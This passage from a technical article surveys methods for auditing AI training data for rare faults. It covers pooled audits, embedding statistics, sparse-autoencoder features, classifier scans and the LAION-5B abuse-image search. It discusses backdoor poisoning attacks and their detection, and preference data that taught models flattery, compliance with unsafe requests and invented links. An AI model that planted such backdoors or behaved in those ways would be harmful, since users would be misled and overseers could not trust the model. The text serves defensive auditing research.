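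Pooling audits worked better than adding most of the tools. Egler and colleagues ran ten audits with only row reading and model queries, then gave the ten conclusions to another auditor, which could read the full transcripts and investigate further. This final auditor detected 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for single audits with the same tools. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected 50.7%. Separate audits can read different rows, and an auditor that sees ten scores relies less on any one erratic result. A single audit cost about $1, while the fine-tuning itself cost $120 on average, so running ten is affordable.

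The summarizing tool would be harder to use on a large dataset. One pass over the invented dataset would cost $75 at $0.25 per million input tokens, the price of Claude 3 Haiku in 2024. But if the model wrongly copied 1% of the clean rows, the 10,000 chunk results would contain about 10,000 clean rows, or 3 million tokens, along with the 250 harmful answers. The auditor could no longer read all the results in one context window and would have to rely on the merged report.

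A merged report can mislead an auditor even when it contains the right evidence. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), an AI auditor had to trace problems in a chain of AI agents to their origin. It scored 60.3% when it read the raw documentation and 4.1% when it read reports on the same episodes. The reports included a conclusion reached earlier in the chain, and the auditor tended to adopt it. Deleting the single clause that stated this conclusion raised the score by 41.2 percentage points. The effect depends on how often the earlier conclusion is wrong, and deleting the conclusion made no difference when Claude models wrote the reports. Still, an auditor who designs a summarizer should probably have it report observations separately from verdicts.

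### Proposing patterns and testing them

Another approach uses a model only to suggest how the audited dataset might differ from a reference dataset. The model reads a small sample from each and proposes short descriptions of the differences. A checker then judges whether each description fits each of many more rows from both datasets, and a program compares the results. The model's suggestions can be unreliable, because this test filters out the bad ones.

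Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, built an early system of this kind. Their proposer, GPT-3, could take only five texts from each collection at a time, so they ran it repeatedly on different samples to collect 60 descriptions. A second model, the checker, compared 400 random pairs of texts to rank the descriptions by how often they held. They tested the system on 54 pairs of text collections whose differences people had already described, and counted a success if one of the system's top five descriptions came close to the human one. The smaller version of GPT-3 succeeded on 4 of the 54 pairs, or 7%, without the checker and on 17 with it. Fine-tuning the proposer raised this to 33, or 61%, and a larger proposer reached 41, or 76%.

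The system also found faults in datasets. One popular dataset for training models to recognize subjective language actually contrasts film reviews with plot summaries, a fact that several recent papers had overlooked. In a spam dataset, hyperlinks were such a reliable sign of spam that models trained on it treated every message with a link as spam.

A proposer can suggest so many patterns that some will pass the test by chance. To guard against this, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, divided each collection in half. The system proposed and checked descriptions on one half, and people tested a selection of them on the other, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit false discoveries. The researchers selected 21 descriptions, partly because they seemed likely to hold up, and 13 did. On 300 artificial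 problems with known answers, GPT-4 found the right difference 27% of the time with a checker and 8% without. Its success rate with the checker fell to 15% when it wasn't told what kind of difference to look for, which suggests the method may work less well for auditors who don't know what they are looking for.

Later systems keep this basic design and improve the testing:

- *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares responses from two versions of a model. The proposer usually sees 20 pairs. A blinded judge then tests each hypothesis on new pairs, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits false discoveries to an expected 5%.
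- *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) applies the method to pictures. It proposes ten differences from 20 images on each side and scores them on the full datasets. In one variant, it starts from the difference between the average embeddings of the two sides.
- *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (2025) has Gemini name themes that distinguish two groups of documents, and a person labels new documents to test them. It also estimates how much of the overall difference the themes account for. A value near zero warns the researcher that the themes have missed most of it.

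*What is different between these datasets?* (Babbar, Guo and Rudin, 2024) includes a similar method for text in a broader toolbox. A language model defines attributes that a person can understand, which the toolbox then uses to compare the datasets.

The test can detect fault C easily, but the proposer is unlikely to suggest it. If the auditor has a reference dataset as large as the audited one, testing all the comparisons in both gives an expected z-score of about 8.9, well above the threshold after correcting for 10,000 hypotheses. But a proposer that reads 20 rows will see only about two product comparisons. The favoured product wins both 27% of the time, compared with 25% in unbiased data, so no model could notice the lean from those rows.

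The proposer doesn't have to notice the pattern, however. A model that sees only two product comparisons could still propose counting who wins them. An auditor should therefore ask the proposer what might be worth counting as well as what looks different. This produces far more hypotheses to test, most of them useless.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of that cost by running every text through a language model with a sparse autoencoder in one pass. This records which of about 61,500 labelled features appear in each text. The method then looks for features that are more common in one dataset than in another, or that appear together unexpectedly often. A language model checks the most promising results against the texts. When comparing datasets, this method found larger differences on average than a language model asked to propose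 them, at between an eighth and half the cost.

To test their method for finding features that appear together, Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The method recovered the combinations. A language model that read all 1,000 texts at once found them in some runs but not in others, though only the order of the texts changed. A summarizer might be just as inconsistent, so an auditor should shuffle the rows and run it again before trusting a report that nothing is wrong.

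The method also found a flaw in real training data. In 10,000 rows of the post-training data for Tulu 3, an open model, mathematical prompts correlated with the word "hope" in the responses. Many of those responses contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the data. Tulu 3 learned the phrase and used it even when answering some programming questions. A language model that read the same data in batches did not find the pattern.

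This approach can count only what the autoencoder represents. It would miss fault C unless some feature responds to which product wins. The autoencoder that Jiang and colleagues used lacks labels for about 4,000 of its 65,536 features, possibly because its supplier had removed many of the harmful ones. That would be a serious gap for an auditor looking for fault A.

### Clustering conversations

Anthropic faced a similar problem with the conversations people have with Claude, which are too numerous and too private for employees to read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the company's system for finding patterns in them. It combines short summaries with counts:

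1. A model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wants done.
2. A program computes an embedding of each answer and groups similar answers into clusters.
3. A model reads a sample from each cluster and gives it a title and description.
4. A model arranges the clusters into broader categories, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen and work down to thousands.

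A program counts the conversations in each cluster, so the analyst knows how common a pattern is, which a summary of summaries might not show. The categories come from the data, so nobody has to list them beforehand.

Tamkin and colleagues checked each step by hand. Of 200 conversation summaries, 96% were accurate, and most errors came from long conversations in which the summary left out some of the user's requests. The titles fitted about 97% of the clusters, and on average 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. To test the steps together, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 20 known categories and had Clio assign its clusters to those categories. It placed 94% of the conversations correctly, where guessing would give 5%. On a similar set of conversations about harmful subjects, it placed 84% correctly. The researchers attribute the difference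 partly to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects when summarizing and generating the conversations.

These figures are good evidence that Clio recovers common subjects but weak evidence about rare ones, because the average category in the main test made up 5% of the data, while fault A makes up 0.025% of the invented dataset.

Clio can reveal some patterns that no single conversation shows. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Any one of these conversations might have looked harmless to an analyst, but a large cluster of similar requests from many accounts was suspicious.

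The question used in the first step determines what else Clio can find. If the question is about each row's subject, the product comparisons of fault C will form one or more large clusters with harmless-looking titles. An auditor who notices them can run Clio again with a question about which product each response favors, and the counts will show the lean toward one product. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run costs $48.81 for 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. At the same prices, the million shorter rows of the invented dataset would cost about $310 per question.

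Clio discards clusters that come from too few people or conversations, to protect users' privacy. If fault A's 250 harmful answers covered many subjects, they could end up in clusters below the minimum size, or scattered among harmless rows on the same subjects. An auditor of training data may not need this privacy rule and could keep the small clusters, but would then have many more titles to read.

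## Embedding statistics

Clio uses embeddings to group rows for people to read. An auditor can also do arithmetic on the embeddings, such as averaging them over the whole dataset. An embedding of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, where similar texts lie close together. A direction in this space may correspond to a property such as formality, though most directions have no name. The calculations below use d = 768, a common size. The embeddings of the invented dataset's million rows then take up about 3 gigabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory.

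### What a program can compute

Several statistics are cheap to compute over all the rows:

- The mean embedding is the dataset's average position. A program needs only 768 running totals to find it.
- The covariance records how much the rows vary in each direction. Its leading directions are those along which they vary most, often because of differences in subject or language.
- Clusters are groups of rows that lie close together.
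- An outlier score measures how far a row lies from the rest, for instance by its distance from the mean.
- A distance between datasets measures how differently two sets of rows are spread through the space.

A widely used distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed into a statistical test. For m audited rows x and n reference rows y, the estimate is

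MMD² = Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / [m(m − 1)] + Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / [n(n − 1)] − 2 Σᵢ,ⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / (mn).

The function k, called a kernel, measures the similarity of two embeddings. The formula adds the average similarities within each of the two datasets and subtracts twice the average similarity between the datasets. If both datasets come from the same source, a row is on average as similar to rows in the other dataset as to rows in its own, so the terms roughly cancel.

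The kernel determines which differences between the distributions MMD measures. If k is the dot product, MMD² estimates the squared distance between the two mean embeddings. With a Gaussian kernel, which falls off smoothly as two points move apart, it also reflects differences in spread and shape. Gretton and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the true MMD with such a kernel is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

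To judge whether a distance is larger than chance would produce, the auditor can shuffle rows between the two datasets, as Niu and colleagues did with documents. The full formula compares every pair of rows, or about two trillion pairs for two datasets of a million rows each. Gretton and colleagues also give a version whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of rows. It extracts less information from each row but can process many more rows.

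### The price of not knowing where to look

Suppose rows vary with standard deviation σ in every direction, and a bias shifts their average by δ in one direction. The average of n independent rows has a standard deviation of only σ/√n in each direction, but the shift is still δ. With a million rows, that standard deviation is a thousandth of σ, so a shift far too small to see in any single row can be visible in the average.

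If the auditor knows the direction of a shift in the embeddings, they can measure each row's position along it and ignore everything else. If the mean shifts by δ and the rows have standard deviation σ along that direction, the expected shift in a sample of n rows is δ√n/σ standard errors from zero, so the number of rows needed to detect it grows as σ²/δ².

An auditor who doesn't know the direction has to test whether the mean has moved at all, by measuring the length of the shift. Noise makes this length positive even in unbiased data:

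1. In each direction, noise adds σ²/n on average to the squared length, for a total of dσ²/n. The auditor can calculate this amount and subtract it.
2. The amount also fluctuates from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of √(2d)σ²/n. The auditor can't subtract the fluctuation.
3. The bias adds δ². To stand out, δ² must be large compared with √(2d)σ²/n, so the number of rows needed grows as √d·σ²/δ².

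*Gaussian Mean Testing Made Simple* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia, 2022) gives a test that achieves this rate for normally distributed data. The test takes the dot product of the averages of two separate samples. The noise in the two samples is independent, so the result stays near zero unless a shift has moved both averages the same way. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) proves that no test can do fundamentally better without information about the direction of the shift, which would remove the factor of √d.

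Chen and Qin (2010), in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*, derive a power formula that supplies the constants. For N rows from each of two datasets and a 5% false alarm rate, the power is

Φ(−1.645 + Nδ² / (2√(2d)σ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. With d = 768, 80% power takes about 195σ²/δ² rows from each dataset. With a known direction it takes about 12.4σ²/δ², so not knowing the direction multiplies the reading by 16.

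For Fault C, a generous assumption is that one direction records the verdict perfectly, with +1 for a win by the favoured product and −1 for a loss, and that the other 767 directions contain only noise with a standard deviation of 1. The lean then moves the average along that one direction from 0 to 0.04 among the product comparisons. An auditor who knows the direction needs about 7,700 comparisons from each dataset, the same as for a direct count. Without knowing it, the auditor needs 122,000, but the dataset has only 100,000. If the auditor also doesn't separate the comparisons from the other rows, the shift shrinks to 0.004 and they need 12 million rows.

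These figures assume that rows vary equally in all directions. In real embeddings, a few directions can account for much of the variation, and noise in those directions can hide a shift elsewhere. Hotelling's test, the classical remedy, rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction. Chen and Qin explain that the test breaks down when there are nearly as many dimensions as rows, because the variation can't be estimated reliably. This problem is common in genetics, but an auditor with a million rows and 768 dimensions can rescale safely.

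An auditor who suspects a particular fault can often construct the direction to test. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to personality traits. Given a description of a trait, a program collects the model's activity when the trait is present and when it is absent, then subtracts one average from the other. Projecting training rows onto the resulting vector can flag those likely to teach the trait, including some that content filters miss. For fault C, the auditor could write a few hundred pairs of reviews that differ only in which product wins, subtract one group's average embedding from the other's, and test the dataset along that direction.

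### Outliers and shared leans

Outlier detection methods need no reference dataset, but they work only if the faulty rows are a minority that differs from the rest. Several of these methods come from research on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants training examples that make a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, train an image classifier on the suspect data and take its internal representation of every image with a given label. They find the direction in which these representations vary most (the leading direction of their covariance), score each image by its squared distance from the mean along that direction, and remove the highest scorers. In their experiments, 250 poisoned images among 5,000 with the same label were enough to plant a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. After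 they removed the suspect images and retrained the network, the trigger caused errors at a rate within 1% of that of a network trained on clean data.

The method works only if the representation separates poisoned images from clean ones, and it failed on raw pixels. A classifier trained on the poisoned data provides this separation because the trigger strongly predicts the label, so training amplifies it. A general-purpose embedding model is not trained on the dataset being audited, so this mechanism does not amplify that dataset's faults.

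Tran and colleagues also prove that the method works if the squared distance between the group averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the faulty share and σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. This minimum distance is about 11 standard deviations for a share of 5%, 24 for fault B, and 155 for fault A. The constant is loose, so the method may work at smaller distances, but rare faults need much greater separation. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of program code, reports that attacks on these models always succeeded even when only 1% of the data was poisoned.

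Activation clustering also begins by training a network on the suspect data. The method, described in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), reduces the dimensions of the last hidden layer's activations and divides each class into two clusters. These are meant to separate clean examples from poisoned ones, which receive the same label for different reasons. The algorithm always returns two clusters, even for clean data, so the auditor must judge whether the division indicates poisoning. A survey, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), adds that the two groups may not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel.

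An isolation forest needs no trained classifier. It repeatedly picks one of the embedding's d numbers at random and splits the rows at a random value of that number. Unusual rows tend to end up alone after few splits. The method can miss a fault that is spread across many numbers, because a distance of 5 standard deviations spread evenly over 768 of them moves each by only 0.18 standard deviations.

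The table compares the three faults, again assuming equal variation in every direction. It also assumes that rows with fault A or B lie 5 standard deviations from clean rows, and that one direction perfectly encodes fault C's verdicts.

| | Fault A | Fault B | Fault C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the dataset's mean, in standard deviations | 0.00125 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Rows needed from each dataset, direction known | 8 million | 5,000 | 770,000 |
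| Rows needed from each dataset, direction unknown | 125 million | 78,000 | 12 million |
| Change in variance along the fault's direction | +0.6% | +25% | almost none |

Comparing means works well for fault B but can't detect fault A, because 250 rows in a million hardly move an average. Outlier scores suit fault A better if the auditor knows the direction in which the harmful answers differ from clean rows. A cutoff at 4.5 standard deviations along that direction would catch about 170 of the 250 harmful answers and about three clean rows. Without the direction, an outlier score based on distance from the mean is nearly useless, because the squared distance of a clean row averages 768 and varies by about 39, while a harmful answer adds only 25. Fault A's direction also wouldn't be the leading direction of the covariance, because fault A adds only 0.6% to the variance and almost any difference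 in subject would add more.

Outlier methods cannot find fault C, because both verdicts are equally ordinary. They also cannot find a bias that every row shares, as in the datasets of Jürß and Liò. Comparing means works best on a shared bias. If the bias shifts every row by a tenth of a standard deviation, about 19,500 rows from each dataset are enough to detect it without knowing its direction.

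An experiment on a related problem, model extraction attacks, compares the two approaches directly. In these attacks, somebody sends a language model many queries and trains a copy on the answers. Each query looks plausible, but the set as a whole differs from normal traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, embedded batches of 1,500 queries and compared them with past benign traffic using MMD. They set the alarm threshold by comparing benign batches with each other, so the detector needed no examples of attacks.

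Across 14 pairings of attack and normal queries, the detector flagged 0.3% of benign batches. It detected 59% of mixed batches when attack queries made up 5% of the batch, 93.7% at 10% and 100% at 25%. The best of six alternatives scored each query by its distance from normal traffic, adjusted for how much that traffic varies. It detected 70.5% of mixed batches at the 5% level but also flagged 14.2% of benign ones.

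The attack queries were hardest to detect when their content resembled that of benign ones. Rare faults would also need far larger batches. If the required batch size grows with the inverse square of the faulty share, as the theory predicts, a 1% share like fault B's would need about 150,000 rows to match the result at 10%.

### What a significant difference means

With a million rows from each dataset, the test for an unknown direction has 80% power to detect a shift as small as 0.014 standard deviations. Real datasets differ by more than that for harmless reasons. If cooking questions lie 1.4 standard deviations from other rows, a dataset with one percentage point more of them shifts by 0.014, over three times as much as fault C shifts it. An auditor therefore learns very little from a significant difference alone.

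In *CondRelBench* (2026), a benchmark drawn from medical abstracts, Reddit posts and synthetic text, all three pairs of sources differed significantly in MMD tests. The corrected p-value was 0.003 each time, which is what 1,000 shuffles would give if none produced a distance as large as the real one. Medical abstracts obviously differ from Reddit posts, and the result does not suggest that anything is wrong with either.

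Differences between two sets of images can be hard to notice. *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines tests of whether a model trained on certain images. An image classifier could often tell the "training" images from the reference ones without using the model, so the tests had partly been measuring differences between the two sets. In one collection, the two sets were taken more than a decade apart, with more giraffes in the older set and more ships in the newer one. In another, the sets differed in fine image detail that people would be unlikely to see.

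Auditors can reduce the problem by matching the reference dataset on subject, length and date, or by comparing responses to the same prompts, as Jürß and Liò did. They also need to know how large a distance is normal. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) measured the shift between 192 pairs of prompt sets in four ways and repeated the measurements in 72 settings with random sampling. An auditor could similarly measure distances between random halves of one dataset and between several trusted datasets, and treat only larger distances as suspicious.

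A small distance doesn't rule out an important difference either, because the embedding may not represent the feature that matters. Jiang and colleagues grouped 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems by their embeddings, hoping to find different styles of reasoning. The groups were about money, time and counting objects, even when the embedding model was instructed to attend to reasoning style. A search using ordinary embeddings for text in which a model was stuck in a repetitive loop returned a document about loops instead of one that contained a loop. Two product reviews with opposite verdicts share most of their content, so an embedding that mainly reflects subject matter may place them very close together. An auditor can check for this problem by planting a known fault in clean data and testing whether the method finds it.

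A distance also doesn't show how the audited rows differ from the reference rows. MMD can partly show this with a function that Gretton and colleagues call the witness function. Its value for any text is the text's average similarity to the audited rows minus its average similarity to the reference rows. The auditor can read the texts with the highest and lowest values, but still has to guess what each group has in common.

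### Comparing named features

Sparse autoencoders address the last two problems by replacing an embedding's unnamed directions with features that people can often interpret. The autoencoder takes a list of numbers, h, that represents a language model's internal activity at some point in a text. It converts h into a much longer list, z, in which nearly all the entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild h from z. *LatentDiff* (2026), which uses the method to compare datasets of millions of images, writes the two steps as

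z = σ(Wₑₙ꜀ᵀ(h − b)) and ĥ = W_dec z + b.

Here σ is a function that usually keeps only the largest entries, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offset b to make ĥ close to h. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to respond to one recognizable thing. To label an entry, Jiang and colleagues show a language model ten phrases that activate it and ten that don't, and ask what the first ten have in common.

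Jiang and colleagues tested their comparison of feature counts on descriptions of films from different genres and on answers written in different tones. A judge model gave each of the top five features 1 point if it matched the known difference and half a point if it was related. The average score was 0.75 for films and 0.8 for tones. They also compared answers from Grok-4 with those of nine other models and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often, by 20 percentage points.

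Named features also reduce the number of rows needed to find a difference in an unknown direction. Suppose that one feature is active exactly when a response prefers fault C's favoured product. It would be active in 52,000 rows of the invented dataset and 50,000 rows of an equally large reference dataset, a difference of 6.4 standard deviations. Testing 65,536 features with a Bonferroni correction requires a difference of about 4.8 standard deviations. An auditor who had not suspected the product would therefore have about a 95% chance of finding the lean, whereas the test on ordinary embeddings would have needed 12 million rows. The feature test needs fewer rows because the rows where the feature is inactive add little noise, and because testing a long list of features requires less data than searching every possible direction.

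However, few autoencoders are likely to have such a feature for two particular brands. If the verdict showed only in a combination of two features, the auditor would have to test about two billion pairs, and the chance of finding the lean would fall below 50%. An autoencoder may also split one concept among several features. If 20 features each covered a twentieth of the favourable verdicts, the difference in each would be only 1.4 standard deviations. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that two autoencoders that work equally well need not learn the same features, so a second autoencoder might divide the data differently.

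### Predicting what preference data will teach

The most thorough test of this approach compares its predictions with what a model learned. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied Dolci, an open collection of post-training data. Part of Dolci is preference data, in which each prompt comes with a chosen response and a rejected one. Training on this data makes the model more likely to write responses like the chosen ones. The rejected response is a convenient reference because it answers the same prompt.

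They first grouped autoencoder features that tend to be active together, which reduces the problem of divided concepts. Their main method then works in four steps:

1. It groups the preference pairs by the concepts that appear in either response. It ignores which response they appear in, so the grouping doesn't build in the answer.
2. For each pair and each group of features, it measures whether the features appear more in the chosen response or the rejected one.
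3. It compares the average inside each group of pairs with the average outside it, using Welch's test, a standard test for a difference between two means. Chosen responses may activate more features simply because they are longer, and this comparison removes such effects when they are common to the whole dataset.
4. It repeats the calculation on two halves of the data and keeps only differences with the same sign in both.

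The last check is weak by itself, since a difference due to chance would pass it half the time. Bhalla and colleagues got better evidence by training Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, on the preference data and measuring which features became more or less common in its responses. The predictions explained 90% of the variance in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). A second method, which looks for effects limited to certain kinds of prompt, had an R² of 0.58. Many of its groups contain only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably. Both figures come from responses to Dolci's own prompts, so predictions for unfamiliar prompts could be less accurate.

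The methods also found preference pairs that rewarded complying with unsafe requests. After training on the data, four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters refused harmful requests less often. Other pairs rewarded giving flattering answers to speculative physics questions, writing questionable fan fiction, recognizing benchmark questions, and adding links (almost always invented) to answers on sensitive subjects. Training increased all four behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B.

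The best intervention reduced these four patterns on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Filtering out the fan fiction did not stop the model from writing more of it. A version of the method for data without rejected responses found a much larger group of similar stories in the earlier fine-tuning data. The preference training had probably strengthened a tendency the model already had, so an auditor who examined only one stage's data would have missed part of the cause.

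Feature comparisons can also reveal faults in what people reward. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain human preferences in seven datasets. They found that a small number of readable features accounted for most of the signal that predicts people's choices. Preferences sometimes conflicted between datasets. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while annotators for two other datasets disliked them. Users of LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples in the LMArena dataset improved safety by 37% with no loss of general performance.

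## Trained classifiers

The embedding statistics above compare datasets without any training, so ordinary differences in subject and style can hide the difference an auditor is looking for. A classifier learns from labelled examples which differences to use. A content classifier is trained on examples of a known fault, such as insults, and then scores every row for that fault. A classifier two-sample test needs no examples of a fault, because the auditor trains a model to tell rows of the audited dataset from rows of a reference dataset. If the model does better than chance on held-out rows, the two datasets differ.

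### Scanning every row for a known fault

Suppose a content classifier catches 90% of faulty rows and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. For fault B, it flags 9,000 of the 10,000 insulting replies and about 9,900 clean rows, so nearly half of its flags are correct. An equally accurate classifier for harmful instructions flags about 10,200 rows, of which 225 (2.2%) have fault A.

A list of flagged rows is still useful even if 98% of them are false positives. An auditor who reads 400 of the flagged rows finds about nine harmful answers, compared with an average of 0.1 in 400 random rows. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs to read about 135 flagged rows instead of 11,900 random ones. At $10 per million input tokens, an AI auditor could read the whole list for about $31.

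When a fault is rare, the false positive rate matters much more than the sensitivity. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. They calculate that if the true share is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong. For fault A, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.02% for half of the flags to be right. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add only 25 correct flags.

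A classifier's mistakes can also follow a pattern. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) collects evidence on filters developers use to clean web text. The quality filter for GPT-3's training data tended to favour text from wealthier, urban and larger schools. The blocklist for C4, a popular collection of web text, was more likely to remove text mentioning marginalized identities. An auditor who deletes every flagged row may therefore replace a concentrated fault with a diffuse bias. Deleting the 10,200 rows flagged for fault A would remove about 10,000 clean ones. If most of those were sensible answers about chemistry or medicine, the remaining training data would contain fewer such answers.

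### Correcting a scan with a hand-read sample

A scan's raw count can be badly wrong. The classifier flags 1.89% of rows for fault B, nearly twice the true 1%. The Rogan–Gladen correction can fix the count if the auditor knows the classifier's error rates. Otherwise, the auditor can read some rows from the dataset and use them to correct the count.

*M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (Kluger and Bates, 2026) sets out a general scheme for this. In the first phase, every row gets an easily obtained measurement, which here is the classifier's score. In the second, the auditor reads a random sample of rows, and a row's chance of selection can depend on its score. The auditor then weights each sampled row by the inverse of that chance, so a row that had a 1 in 50 chance counts as 50 rows. Without these weights, a sample full of flagged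 rows would make the fault look far too common. The second phase can also run in several waves, with the results of each wave guiding the choice of rows for the next.

For fault B, an auditor might read 400 of the 18,900 flagged rows and 400 of the 981,100 unflagged rows. Each sampled flagged row then represents about 47 rows, and each sampled unflagged row about 2,450. On average, the flagged sample contains 190 insults, representing 9,000 in the dataset, and the unflagged sample contains 0.4, representing the 1,000 that the classifier missed.

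Prediction-powered inference is a related method that also works when the auditor reads rows chosen uniformly at random. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a way to get valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give a simple version for estimating an average:

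estimate = average prediction over all rows + average of (truth − prediction) over the hand-read rows.

For fault B, the first term is 1.89%. The second averages −0.89%, because false flags outnumber missed insults by 8,900 in a million rows. The sum is the correct 1.0%.

The correction removes the bias but doesn't always make the estimate more precise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that multiplies each prediction by a weight λ. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and with a suitable λ it is at least as precise as an estimate from the hand-read rows alone. The table shows the standard error for fault B when the auditor reads 800 rows.

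| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random rows, ignoring the classifier | 0.35 |
| Random rows, prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 0.37 |
| Random rows, prediction-powered, best λ (about 0.48) | 0.27 |
| 400 flagged and 400 unflagged rows, with weights | 0.16 |

With λ = 1, the classifier makes the estimate slightly worse, because its errors are more common than the insults. Choosing rows by their flags helps most, giving the same precision as reading about 3,700 random rows. The best split would put about three quarters of the reading into the unflagged rows, where most of the remaining uncertainty lies.

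A scan makes fault A much easier to find but does little to show how much of it remains. If an auditor reads 400 flagged and 400 unflagged rows and finds harmful answers only among the flagged ones, then by the rule of three, up to 0.75% of the unflagged rows, or about 7,400, could still be harmful. Lowering that limit to 250 rows requires reading about 11,900 unflagged rows, as many as the auditor would have to read without a classifier. The auditor could instead rely on the classifier's measured sensitivity, but that figure may not hold for harmful answers unlike those in the test.

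Dobi and colleagues use a similar design at Pinterest. The chance that an item enters the sample rises with its number of views and its risk score, and a small constant keeps every item's chance above zero. If the scores influence the selection too strongly, a few items get very large weights and the estimate becomes erratic. A language model, rather than people, labels the sample, which is about 15 times faster and over 10 times cheaper. Pinterest had run the system daily for more than a year.

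The same correction makes a small model usable for detecting fault C. Suppose the model records the winner of all 100,000 product comparisons but makes the one-sided error described earlier, crediting the favoured product with 4% of its rival's wins. If a careful person also reads about 300 randomly chosen comparisons, prediction-powered inference removes the error and has about 80% power to detect fault C. Without the model, the person would have to read about 3,860 comparisons for the same power.

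These methods depend on how the auditor chose the hand-read rows. Rows that somebody happened to notice have no known chance of selection, so weighting cannot correct for how they were chosen. Song and colleagues also warn against "double-dipping", or training the classifier on the same rows later used to correct its estimates. The classifier makes unusually few mistakes on those rows, so the correction is too small and the confidence interval too narrow.

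### Two scans of whole collections

LAION-5B is a list of 5.8 billion links to web images, with captions, that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes a search that combined classifiers with other methods. LAION, the non-profit that made the dataset, had already scored every image with a safety classifier. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the researchers began with the images that the classifier had tagged as unsafe. They compared these with databases of known abuse images using PhotoDNA, which reduces an image to a fingerprint. They also matched cryptographic hashes (codes that identify exact copies of a file) and looked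 for images whose embeddings lay close together.

Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says the researchers did not view the material themselves. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where possible. According to LAION (2024), the investigation identified 1,008 links, or 0.000017% of the dataset. A random sample would need about 17 million images for a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

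The researchers called their count "a significant undercount". The search started from the classifier's flags, so it could miss any image the classifier had not flagged. The databases contain only images that somebody has already reported. Thiel found new candidates that outside organizations then verified, which shows that the databases were incomplete.

LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in August 2024. Two child-protection organizations had supplied 16.2 million hashes of known material. LAION compared these and hashes from Thiel against the hashes it had computed for the whole dataset in 2023, and it found and removed 2,236 links without opening any of them. LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. But the bound covers only material the organizations already knew about, and the hashes LAION used would not match an image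 that somebody had resized or saved again.

The vast majority of the matches scored above 0.99 on LAION's safety classifier, where 1 is the most unsafe. LAION therefore also removed images that scored above 0.95 if keyword filters flagged their text. This deleted 65 million rows, about 29,000 for every link that matched a hash. Even so, 92 of the samples Thiel reported had scored below 0.95. LAION concluded that current filters alone were not reliable enough and recommended that dataset builders also use hash lists.

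The training data for classifiers of such content can have the same problem. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection later found abuse images in NudeNet, a dataset for training nudity detectors. The Centre counted more than 250 academic works that had cited or used the dataset, or used a classifier trained on it.

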